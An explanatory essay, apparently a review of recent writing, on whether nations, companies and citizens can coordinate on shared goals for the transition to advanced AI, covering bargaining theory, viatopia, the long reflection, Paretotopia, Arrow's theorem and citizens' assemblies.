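| 30% | $10 to $90 |
| 50% | $30 to $70 |
| 65% | $45 to $55 |
| 75% | No stable deal |

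A very strong defensive advantage would make agreements unnecessary, while a moderate one would make them easier to reach and keep.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Satellites can show how many data centres a country has, but not which algorithms it runs, so states may misjudge each other's progress. The essay treats commitment as the greater difficulty. Its author thinks that a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive advantage over all others. Nobody could then hold it to an earlier promise to share the benefits, even a sincere one.

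Agreements would also be easier to reach if people's aims became more alike. Assadi considers several ways this could happen. As people get richer, each extra dollar usually matters less to them, so they have less to gain from fighting over it. Some political disputes may really be about facts that better research could settle, and people's moral views might converge if they reflected for long enough. He treats these only as possibilities, since the effect of wealth, for instance, depends on a feature of human psychology that could change.

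### How AI could make agreements easier

AI could help with some of these obstacles by improving forecasts, which might prevent conflicts that start from a mistake. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Austria and Russia had understood that they were starting a total war. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) proposes automated forecasting and scenario planning to give decision-makers a clearer view of global risks.

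Negotiation could become much easier. If 50 parties each need to settle something with every other party, that takes 1,225 negotiations. In *On the emergence of history's reins*, Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D suggest that AI systems could act for people or organizations in many such talks at once, then bring the agreements back for approval. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* likewise predicts that AI will make complex negotiations among many parties far more manageable.

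AI could also help parties prove a claim without revealing all the evidence for it. The United States, for example, might struggle to show that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without exposing the weapons it would use. Two sides could give their secrets to AI agents created for one negotiation and deleted afterward. An AI inspector could examine a sensitive site and report only whether its owner was keeping an agreement, an idea that also appears in proposals for verifying limits on AI itself. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true while keeping the supporting information private.

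Commitments are harder. Under one existing proposal, countries would deposit money when they sign a treaty and lose it if they break the terms. Assadi also discusses "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests reliable lie detection, or a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own government overpower other countries. Outsiders would need a way to confirm that the system would refuse.

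A programming contest in 2015 showed how difficult it can be to trust jointly built machines. Contestants had to write inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look honest to expert judges but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones.

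Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because if the systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about one another's intentions from the code than people learn from brain scans.

### Evidence from AI agents that bargain

Economists have speculated about a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents reduce transaction costs (the time, effort and money that bargaining takes) so much that people reach many deals they would now miss. The name refers to Ronald Coase, who argued that rational parties would always reach efficient bargains if there were no transaction costs. Research on actual AI agents suggests that low transaction costs are not enough to ensure efficient bargains.

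*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues found that AI agents negotiating in consumer markets could produce systematically lopsided results. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes large differences in such agents' performance, along with overspending and unreasonable deals. If richer parties could afford better negotiators, cheap bargaining might produce more agreements but worse terms for everyone else.

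Agents can also miss deals that would benefit everyone. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a dozen AI agents ask to license the same work at once. The creator's agent takes this as a sign of high demand and raises the price, the others refuse to pay, and nobody gets a licence. Agents could repeat such mistakes thousands of times before a person noticed.

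Better rules might prevent some of these failures. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops contracts that AI agents negotiate and carry out themselves, for cases in which one agent has to give something up first and the other could then take advantage of it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that existing technical standards let an agent find a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but none includes a way to allocate the resource when many agents want it. The Alanya fishers needed years of experiments to work out how to allocate a few dozen fishing sites.

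All this work concerns commercial dealings, where courts and companies can often step in. It provides little evidence about whether AI could help rival states agree on matters of survival.

### How AI could make agreements harder

AI can help people deceive as well as verify. A government might use it to fake evidence or find weaknesses in an inspection system. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

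The ability to make firm commitments could also backfire. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AI systems that could bind themselves in ways people cannot. Suppose two of them are dividing $100, and each irrevocably commits to accepting no less than $60, hoping the other will give way. They then cannot agree, although each would have preferred $40 to a fight.

Coordination may become easier because fewer people have a say. *On the emergence of history's reins* notes that AI could let a small group manage a large organization closely without relying on deputies it did not trust. Mass unemployment could concentrate power further. A few powerful actors might then easily agree on a direction for everyone, but humanity as a whole would not have chosen it.

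Better tools would also help people coordinate for harmful purposes, such as secretly fixing prices. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, another version of Forethought's article, calls the general acceleration of coordination technology "somewhat fraught" and recommends choosing projects carefully. Businesses run by AI could also make competition fiercer, so agreements might have to become much stronger to have the same effect.

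### How likely an unchosen future is

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If such a future is unavoidable when all three are absent, then:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He does not propose any figures. If the three probabilities were, for illustration, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the minimum would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%.

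To get the minimum below 5%, someone would have to be at least 95% sure of one condition, or about 63% sure of each one in turn, assuming the earlier ones had failed. That assumption matters because the conditions are connected. If states never formed a world government, the reason might be a deep mistrust that also prevented weaker agreements.

The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity dies out, or loses control to AI, before competition can determine the future. If that chance were 20%, the minimum would fall to 0.336 × 0.8, or about 27%.

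The argument also depends heavily on the premise that people cannot choose their future without at least one of the conditions. The costly practices that survive today, such as strict limits on nuclear power, show that competition can be weak for generations even when none of the conditions holds. Assadi argues only that competition may not stay weak. Competition might happen to favour a future that many people would have chosen. A few narrow agreements might also rule out the worst practices without strong coordination.

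A more cautious estimate would allow for these possibilities. Let q be the probability of an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent, and r the probability if at least one is present but people fail to make use of it. With the same illustrative figures, the total is:

0.336q + 0.664r

If q is 0.5 and r is 0.1, this comes to about 23%. If q is 1, as Assadi's bound assumes, the total is at least 34% for any r. The formula doesn't determine q, and the evidence for a high value comes mainly from farming and a few other historical cases. But the formula does make the possibility hard to dismiss altogether, which is all that Assadi set out to show.

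### Whether efforts to prevent it would be futile

Assadi raises a puzzle for people who worry about an evolutionary future. They usually worry because they think competition has shaped history more than deliberate decisions have. But if they are right, their own decisions about what to do next may not make much difference either.

He measures how tractable the problem is by how much an effort would reduce the probability of value erosion:

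P(value erosion) − P(value erosion, given the effort)

In the illustrative example, if every evolutionary future involved value erosion, a campaign that raised the chance of strong coordination from 30% to 40% would lower the minimum probability of value erosion from 33.6% to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 28.8%. A reduction of nearly five percentage points would be enormous for something so important, but the campaign would have to achieve that increase in coordination despite competition.

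The puzzle is weaker than it first appears because its historical evidence comes from a time when none of the three conditions was possible on a global scale. Stone Age farmers could not have negotiated with people on other continents, so the fact that they did not choose the spread of farming is weak evidence of what people with modern communications could do. The theory also allows for periods of weak competition, and an agreement made during one of them might last if it changed later incentives.

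Effort may therefore matter most if competition is strong but not overwhelming. If value erosion were 90% likely without any effort, and people could remove only a tenth of that risk, they would reduce it by 9 percentage points. The reduction would be the same if the risk were 10% and they could remove nine-tenths of it. But if the risk were 50% and they could remove half, they would reduce it by 25 points. These figures assume that the problem gets harder to solve as it gets more likely, and nobody knows which case is closest to the truth.

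Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be a more promising remedy than promoting a world government, given the danger of global tyranny.

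## What the shared goals could be

Rivals could coordinate much more easily if they wanted the same result. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two AI developers got 10 each if both held back and 4 each if both raced, while a developer that raced alone got 12 and left the other with 0. Suppose each developer now cares only about the combined total. If the other holds back, holding back gives a total of 20 and racing gives 12. If the other races, holding back gives 12 and racing gives 8. Holding back gives the higher total in both cases, so both developers will do it even without a penalty or an inspector.

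Goals that only partly overlap can also help. Suppose each developer gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and the other's a weight of w. If its rival holds back, a developer prefers to hold back too when 10 + 10w is more than 12, that is, when w is above 0.2. If its rival races, it still prefers to hold back when 12w is more than 4 + 4w, that is, when w is above 0.5. Between 0.2 and 0.5 the game is a stag hunt, so each developer will hold back if it is reassured that the other will.

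Shared goals remove the conflict of interest, but problems of information and organization remain. Two companies that both put safety first may disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous, or neglect a test because each thought the other was doing it. A disagreement about facts can even restart the race. If each company is convinced that only its own methods are safe, each will want to finish first for everyone's sake. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Arel (2025) raises the possibility that the leading AI companies are in roughly this position.

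Goals can also sound alike and still conflict. Francis I of France supposedly joked that he and the emperor Charles V agreed completely, since both wanted Milan. Two governments that each want to lead the world in safe AI have much the same conflict, because only one of them can lead.

### Agreeing on steps without agreeing on reasons

People who disagree about what is ultimately valuable can often agree on what to do next. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". One of his examples, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), is the protection of endangered species. Some people think humans have obligations to nature itself, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope an obscure plant will provide a medicine. They can all support the same law, and a judge can apply it without deciding whose reason is best.

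Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court justice who had served on the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts. The commission relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scale of punishments. Breyer explained that its members had no choice, because good arguments pointed in opposite directions. He suggested that anyone who doubted this could ask their friends to rank all crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and see whether the lists matched.

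People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about cases. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions, since people can endorse free speech or equality under the law while disputing what either requires. Legislators do something similar when they tell a new agency to make "reasonable" rules and leave officials to decide what that means.

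A shared goal could be a broad principle or a particular step. Almost anyone can agree to the principle that "AI should benefit all of humanity", but people start to disagree when they have to apply it. People who fear losing control of AI, mass unemployment or a rival's weapons could all support a particular step, such as a rule that lets inspectors visit large data centres.

Such a coalition might not last. If the inspectors reported that the AI systems were under control, the first supporter might want to relax the rules while the second wanted to tighten them. In addition, Sunstein's evidence comes mainly from courts, which can impose a decision on people who still disagree, but states negotiating over AI usually have no such court.

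### Ideal societies and piecemeal reform

The most ambitious way to choose a direction is to design an ideal society and work towards it. Writers have proposed such designs since Plato's *Republic*, and many now look dreadful. People in every generation have been confident that they knew what a perfect society would be like, so a design from the 2020s would probably look bad to later generations too.

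The philosopher Karl Popper proposed "piecemeal engineering", in which people deal with the worst existing problems one at a time. He thought they could agree more easily about evils in front of them than about a perfect society, and that small reforms would let them notice and correct mistakes. Decades later, the futurist Kevin Kelly called a similar outlook "protopianism".

The philosopher William MacAskill sees much to like in piecemeal reform but thinks it is insufficient for the transition to superintelligence. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that many huge problems will arrive at once and people will need a way to decide which to tackle first. A longer version with notes, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, compares piecemeal reform to a computer program that searches for high ground by always stepping uphill, and so can get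 stuck on a small hill next to a mountain.

Popper's rule for setting priorities was to start with the most urgent evils. This rule works less well for dangers that nobody has experienced yet, and people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. Few approaches work better than piecemeal reform when mistakes are visible and reversible. The case for going beyond it rests on the claim that some decisions about AI will lead to mistakes that are neither visible nor reversible.

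### Viatopia

MacAskill's alternative is an intermediate goal that is worth reaching whatever final outcome people prefer. He calls it viatopia and defines it as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up.

MacAskill borrows an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to work out what such a society would need. Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are also societal primary goods, which would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list is material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from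 trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

He adds several conditions that would help a society reach a good future. Many futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win public debates, and decisions should help people get what they value. These arrangements should also be hard to overturn.

A note defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth 10 qualifies, because its expected value is 58. A society certain to reach a future worth 45 doesn't qualify, because it falls below the required 50.

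The threshold may be harder to reach than it sounds. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes a choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" and a gamble with a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few centuries. Most people would choose the common-sense utopia, which implies that they consider it worth more than a tenth of the best case. The essay argues that this intuition is mistaken, partly because a pleasant future might contain moral catastrophes that people overlook, as people today overlook the treatment of farmed animals. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same society was a viatopia because they disagreed about how good the best future would be.

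In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to the threshold. They imagine a small, well-meaning group that could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum and would otherwise achieve nothing, so its expected value is 10%. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly lead to a society worth 45%, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib say they are unsure which option a supporter of viatopia would recommend.

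The definition only sets out which societies count as viatopias, so it does not oblige anyone to choose the coup. A person who accepts its use of expected value should prefer an expected value of 45 to one of 10. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so his supporters can argue that no future imposed by a dictator would be near-best. The objection is stronger against using viatopia as a slogan, since political movements that adopted the goal might pursue it without comparing expected values.

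MacAskill left a concrete description of viatopia to later essays, and Goldstein and Salib, writing in August 2026, still considered the details an open question. Forethought's earlier series *Better Futures* discusses some practical steps, such as preventing autocracy after AGI, making commitments explicitly temporary, slowing the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and governing space. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill discusses giving AI systems a broad goal like viatopia, a world in which power is widely distributed, AIs are not in charge and people can reflect. He thinks this might be safer than leaving an AI without a goal and letting it acquire one by accident, but he believes experiments should settle the question.

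### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a more specific intermediate state, the long reflection. In it, humanity would first make itself safe and then work out its values before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. MacAskill now regards this as one possible form of viatopia.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of the idea. In one interview, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, after reducing the risk of extinction almost to zero. Ten thousand years is as small a part of a billion years as seven hours is of an 80-year life. His main reason was that intelligent and morally serious people have made terrible mistakes, as Aristotle did when he defended slavery. AI systems could provide arguments, but people would make the judgements,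 at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what was right and then do it.

He hoped the reflection itself could serve as a "convergent goal" that people with very different values would support. They would not necessarily have to agree at the end. If they could not settle some questions, they could devote part of the universe to art and ordinary human flourishing and another part to pure bliss.

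Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would require a frightening amount of control. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that many small decisions tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. People might also grow used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

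Economic growth makes it hard to postpone radical change while a society prepares for it. Goldstein and Salib note that even growth of 3% a year would multiply the size of the economy several hundred times in 200 years. That growth would cause radical change, so a society that wanted to spend those 200 years preparing would have to prevent the growth.

One reply to Hanson is that a long reflection could allow most changes, including expensive ones, and forbid only those that people could never undo. Hanson answers that with enough effort people could undo almost anything short of extinction, so the rule would forbid very little. But a society can treat some decisions as much harder to reverse than others without freezing everything else, and sending self-copying spacecraft to other stars would be a reasonable one to delay. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas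 for a limited time, which is probably the most defensible version of the proposal.

Other defenders say the alternatives could be worse, including extinction or a future in which competition has removed most of what people value. The dispute is partly about values. Hanson would prefer a highly competitive world of digital minds to a period of reflection that never ended, and some of his critics have the opposite preference.

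In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that before the reflection could begin, people might have to make the kinds of decisions it is meant to examine. They might have to create a world government to remove the risk of nuclear war, and enhance their brains or extend their lives to think well enough for long enough. Some group would also have an incentive to break the agreement and claim the galaxy while everyone else was still debating, and preventing this might require authoritarian institutions.

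A much shorter reflection would avoid some of these difficulties, and MacAskill now says that reflection might not take long with superintelligent help. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second. But the dangerous decisions might come before anyone had built such a computer.

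A fast answer would also have to persuade people. Goldstein and Salib ask what should happen if a superintelligence reflected for the equivalent of millions of years and reached conclusions that most people rejected. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the AI could only argue its case, it might change very little.

Slow reflection could also fail by making a society worse at reasoning. This might happen if the society suppressed trade, engineering and even rivalry, where some kinds of false belief lead to failure. If its economy stopped growing, one group could become richer only at another's expense, and groups might use moral arguments to claim a larger share. People have lived in fairly static societies for most of history, but it is hard to think of one that used its stability mainly for moral philosophy.

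MichaelA also quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who doubts that keeping options open is as valuable as it seems. A future run by careful, altruistic people willing to change their minds would already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. Gloor worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return before such people have any influence. This is a reason to work on preventing particular disasters now, even for someone who hopes for a long reflection later.

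### Paretotopia

Under the long reflection, people would have to wait for benefits that may arrive after they die. The engineer Eric Drexler's proposal appeals more directly to self-interest. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler 2018) uses "Paretotopia" for futures in which AI has increased the available resources so much that all parties can gain enormously.

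Suppose two rivals start with half a unit each. If the total grows by 50% and one of them takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.15 units and is much worse off. If the total grows a thousandfold and one rival takes 90%, the other still gets 100 units, or 200 times what it had. Drexler argues that in the second case it makes little sense to risk a war over the larger share.

Like Assadi's point that richer people have less to gain from fighting, this argument relies on diminishing returns. One way to represent them is with logarithmic utility, where doubling a person's resources always adds the same amount to their welfare. Consider a contest that each rival has an even chance of winning. The loser keeps 1 unit and the winner takes the rest. If the total is T, a rival will accept a certain amount x instead of the contest when:

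ln x ≥ ½ ln(T − 1) + ½ ln 1, or x ≥ √(T − 1)

With a total of 4, each rival needs at least 1.73 units, or 43% of the total. With a total of 100, each needs at least 9.95 units, or only about 10%.

| Total to divide | Shares both accept with logarithmic utility | Shares both accept with linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% to 57% | 50% only |
| 100 | 10% to 90% | 50% only |
| 1,000 | 3% to 97% | 50% only |

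Because so many bargains are acceptable, the rivals don't need to agree on what is fair. If utility is linear, meaning every unit is worth the same, each rival values the contest at exactly half the total, so a larger total does not widen the range of acceptable bargains.

The result also depends on the loser keeping only 1 unit however large the total becomes. If the loser kept a quarter of the total, each rival would demand at least 43% whether the total was 4 or 4 million. Abundance makes the rivals more willing to compromise because it gives each of them much more to lose. If new technology were certain to spread and make even the loser rich, they would have less reason to compromise.

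Drexler acknowledges several limits. A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, says that the desire for power over others remains a problem. Two governments that each want to dominate the other are competing for relative power, which growth cannot increase for both. Security is a similar problem, since a state that accepted 10% might fear that its rival would use the other 90% to attack it. Drexler thinks sufficiently good defences could remove this fear, so his proposal partly depends on the defensive advantage that Assadi discusses.

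The rivals also have to see the whole expansion as a single choice. A thousandfold increase could instead arrive as 20 successive increases of about 41%. At each stage, the rivals would be dividing a modest gain and would be strongly tempted to grab most of it.

In 2018, Drexler thought that policymakers would not yet take the prospect of such abundance seriously. He planned to have agreements ready for when events discredited the usual assumptions. These agreements would need to be acceptable to groups as different as the US military and the Chinese Communist Party, or billionaires and the rural poor.

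### Why the powerful might agree

Drexler offers powerful people a reason to share. Arel adds that some of them may already be sympathetic to viatopia. In 2017, the heads of several leading AI companies signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which say that the benefits of AI should be widely shared and that its development needs great care. Arel also expects governments to be receptive, because they already claim to care about their citizens' welfare and safety. Arel thinks most people want a life that is good enough and would accept slower progress in dangerous uses of AI if medicine and education improved quickly.

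This is fairly weak evidence. Signing a list of principles requires almost no sacrifice, and some of the people who signed went on to run companies that are racing each other. Arel accepts that commercial pressure has pulled these companies away from their original aims, and that a country might become less competitive if it were the only one to adopt viatopia. Rivals who shared a goal would therefore still need some of the enforcement or verification that rivals with conflicting goals need.

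A reader of Forethought's essay objected to its use of "we", writing that if "we" could have a productive discussion about where to go, it would already have happened. That doesn't necessarily follow, since people sometimes start discussing a problem only when it becomes urgent. But the proposal does have a related gap, because MacAskill describes what a society would need and says much less about who would give up what to get it.

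### Whether the goals can settle a choice between speed and caution

MacAskill criticizes protopianism for offering no guidance on whether to accelerate AI to cure diseases or slow down to gain wisdom and security. Viatopia partly shares this problem, because its list of societal primary goods includes both material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

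About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that superintelligence could prevent half of these deaths, and that delaying it by a year would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.2 percentage points. The delay would lead to 30 million deaths that superintelligence could have prevented, while the lower risk of extinction would save, on average, 16 million of the 8 billion people alive today. Two people who endorse every item on MacAskill's list could still disagree about the delay. Someone who counts only people alive today should oppose it, while someone who also gives weight to the generations who might follow could easily support it.

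The formal definition does better because it is based on comparing expected values over the whole future. This generally favours caution when the delay is short and the reduction in risk is real. But that result depends on a weight for future generations that many people do not share. The definition also relies on the probabilities that "a highly intelligent and well-informed observer" would assign, and nobody has access to such an observer.

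Intermediate goals can still rule out some policies. A policy that made a few people permanently powerful would conflict with most of these goals, whether those people promised speed or safety. A goal that excludes some options and leaves others open has the same strengths and weaknesses as a broad clause in a constitution, and some institution has to interpret it.

### Whether humanity has common goals at all

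Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They argue that humanity has no coherent set of objectives, so there may be nothing for people to agree on. In wars, colonialism and environmental destruction, groups pursue their own interests at one another's expense, and even a change that makes the world richer usually harms someone. The common wish for humanity to survive identifies what to avoid but provides no principled way to resolve people's other conflicts.

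Sornette and colleagues support this with a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. The underlying difficulty appears when three equal-sized groups rank three AI policies.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Race | Pace | Stop |
| B | Pace | Stop | Race |
| C | Stop | Race | Pace |

Group C might most want to stop, but prefer racing to pacing because if nobody will stop, it wants its own country to win. Two of the three groups then prefer racing to pacing, two prefer pacing to stopping, and two prefer stopping to racing. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy is chosen, a majority would prefer another. Arrow showed that with three or more options, any voting rule that always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must either make one person a dictator, ignore some unanimous preferences, or let the choice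 between two options depend on how people rank a third.

The theorem proves less than Sornette and colleagues need. It concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of preferences, and it does not rule out agreement. If all three groups preferred each of these policies to a nuclear war, Arrow's conditions would require the collective ranking to place the policies above war too. The theorem also uses only the order of people's preferences, and information about how strongly they hold them can sometimes break a circle.

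Stocker raises a similar doubt, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some genuine values conflict and no amount of thought will reconcile them. Ancient Athens and Sparta, for example, developed very different ideas of freedom and citizenship, each with some merit. If Berlin was right, a long reflection might end with several good answers and no way to choose among them. But this would be a stronger objection to a single final destination than to intermediate goals, which are meant for people who will continue to disagree.

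Even intermediate goals are not completely neutral. A religious community that believes it already knows how everyone should live has little reason to keep other futures open, and some people regard material abundance as a temptation. People seem to share a fairly long list of outcomes they want to avoid and a shorter, vaguer list of conditions they would find useful. Sornette and colleagues argue that societies used to manage with this limited agreement because conflicts developed slowly and often stayed local. AI could make conflicts develop faster and connect them more closely, leaving less time to compromise.

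### Sociotechnical grand challenges

A more concrete programme might avoid some of these arguments by starting with institutions that already need repair. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, proposes "sociotechnical grand challenges", which are large, coordinated investments in the human side of the transition to AI. A coalition of 23 people from different sectors, regions and political viewpoints contributed to it. Weyl and colleagues point out that developers have detailed plans for more capable AI, while plans for preparing society rarely go beyond a list of things to rethink.

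The essay covers 12 areas, including privacy, education, scientific research and the workplace. Weyl and colleagues propose dealing with AI systems that impersonate people through "personhood credentials", which would let someone prove they are a unique human being without revealing who they are. To stop AI from giving governments too much power over citizens, they want permanent records of government decisions made with AI, and free legal models to help ordinary people challenge those decisions. For workers, they propose digital credentials that record particular skills and remain valid across states and employers.

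People could support many of these projects for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement on particulars that Sunstein describes. A bank could support personhood credentials to prevent fraud, an election official to detect fake voters, and a privacy campaigner because the alternative might be a central database of faces. People can also tell whether such a project has succeeded, which is much harder with a near-best future.

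Concrete goals can still cause harm or fail. India's digital identity system, Aadhaar, covers more than 1.3 billion people and helped bring hundreds of millions of them into the banking system. Weyl and colleagues note that it also created a means of surveillance, and that some of the poorest people have lost food rations and pensions because of failed identity checks. They also cite the "smart cities" of the 2010s, most of which struggled because their experts could not agree on what problem they were solving.

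Their remedies include lending staff between governments, companies and research laboratories, and promising to buy products that nobody has developed yet. Some of these proposals would create business for technology companies, and all three authors work with Microsoft or Google.

Weyl and colleagues say that societies needed decades of deliberate investment to adapt to industrialization, electricity and the internet, but they do not say how fast AI should advance. If adapting to AI takes nearly as long, their programme will depend on either slower AI development or much faster institutions.

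## Who would set the goals, and how

Philosophers, engineers and invited experts have proposed most of the intermediate goals so far. In the July 2026 statement "We Must Act Now", more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions to steer AI. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that the statement mentions society only once, as the beneficiary.

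AI companies face a similar complaint. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, and replies that nobody elected him to make that choice.

Elected governments could set the goals instead, but they answer only to their own voters, and decisions about frontier AI in Washington or Beijing affect people everywhere. Landemore and others therefore want to ask ordinary citizens, both within countries and across the world, what the goals should be.

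### How a citizens' assembly works

In a citizens' assembly, a group picked by lottery studies an issue and recommends what to do about it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has counted close to 600 such cases (cited in Landemore, 2023).

Taiwan held a citizens' assembly in 2024 on AI-generated advertisements that impersonated Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and were costing people millions of dollars. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, says the organizers sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers, asking what to do about the problem. Thousands of people volunteered, and the organizers chose 447 of them by lottery to match the country's demographics.

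The members of an assembly then learn about the issue, usually from experts and interest groups with different views. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents considered how their local government should use AI. They studied AI's accuracy and bias, the environmental effects of data centres, and how AI could improve county services. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the residents met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each.

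Much of the discussion happens in small groups, where quieter people have more chance to speak. The Taiwanese members met in 44 online rooms of about ten people each, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day.

Finally, the members vote. The Snohomish assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. In Taiwan, 85% of members supported a package that would label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from deepfakes, and slow down services that refused to comply. According to a speech by Tang (2026), the other members said they could live with it.

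An assembly usually can't carry out its own recommendations, so its influence depends on people in power. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate met over seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and made 149 proposals, according to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of such assemblies. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but his government rejected or weakened many of them. In Taiwan, by contrast, several parties supported a law based on an assembly's proposals, and Audrey Tang says that impersonation advertisements fell by 94%.

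That figure comes from a politician who championed the process, and it only compares results before and after the law. Some scammers may have switched to other methods. Making platforms liable might also have worked as well if ministers had thought of it themselves, in which case the assembly's main contribution was to make the law easier to pass.

### Whether a few people can represent everyone

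A small assembly can miss whole groups of people by chance. If a group makes up a share g of the population and a simple lottery draws n members, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is:

(1 − g)ⁿ

If members are chosen at random, a minority making up 5% of the population has about a 13% chance of having no member in an assembly of 40, but only a 0.05% chance in an assembly of 150. A country with 1% of the world's people would have a 37% chance of having no member in a global assembly of 100. Organizers can prevent this by reserving places, as they do when they match an assembly to a country's demographics.

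Correcting for who volunteers is harder. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely as others to accept an invitation. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be worried. Balancing the volunteers by age, sex and region may not change this much, because worried and unworried people can be alike in all three. Organizers could also balance the group by attitude to AI, but only for attitudes they thought to ask about.

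Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who used the term "descriptive representation" for the idea that people who resemble us should represent us. Even if an assembly's members were a perfect sample of the public, the public wouldn't have chosen them and couldn't vote them out.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to lasting democratic publics. This is a serious objection to relying on assemblies alone, because they disband after a few weekends, while a trade union or political party can keep pressing a government for years.

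### An assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, shortly after the heads of several AI companies endorsed pacing, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) called for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already proposed random selection for governing AI, and *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) discussed a global assembly.

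Landemore and Tang describe a race among companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies cite China when they oppose binding rules, so ending the international race would remove the main excuse for the domestic one. Landemore and Tang regard both races as stag hunts, in which each side does best by cooperating if the others do too, so they look for a way to assure each side that the others will cooperate.

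Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but the companies would hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. Landemore and Tang doubt that such evaluators could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

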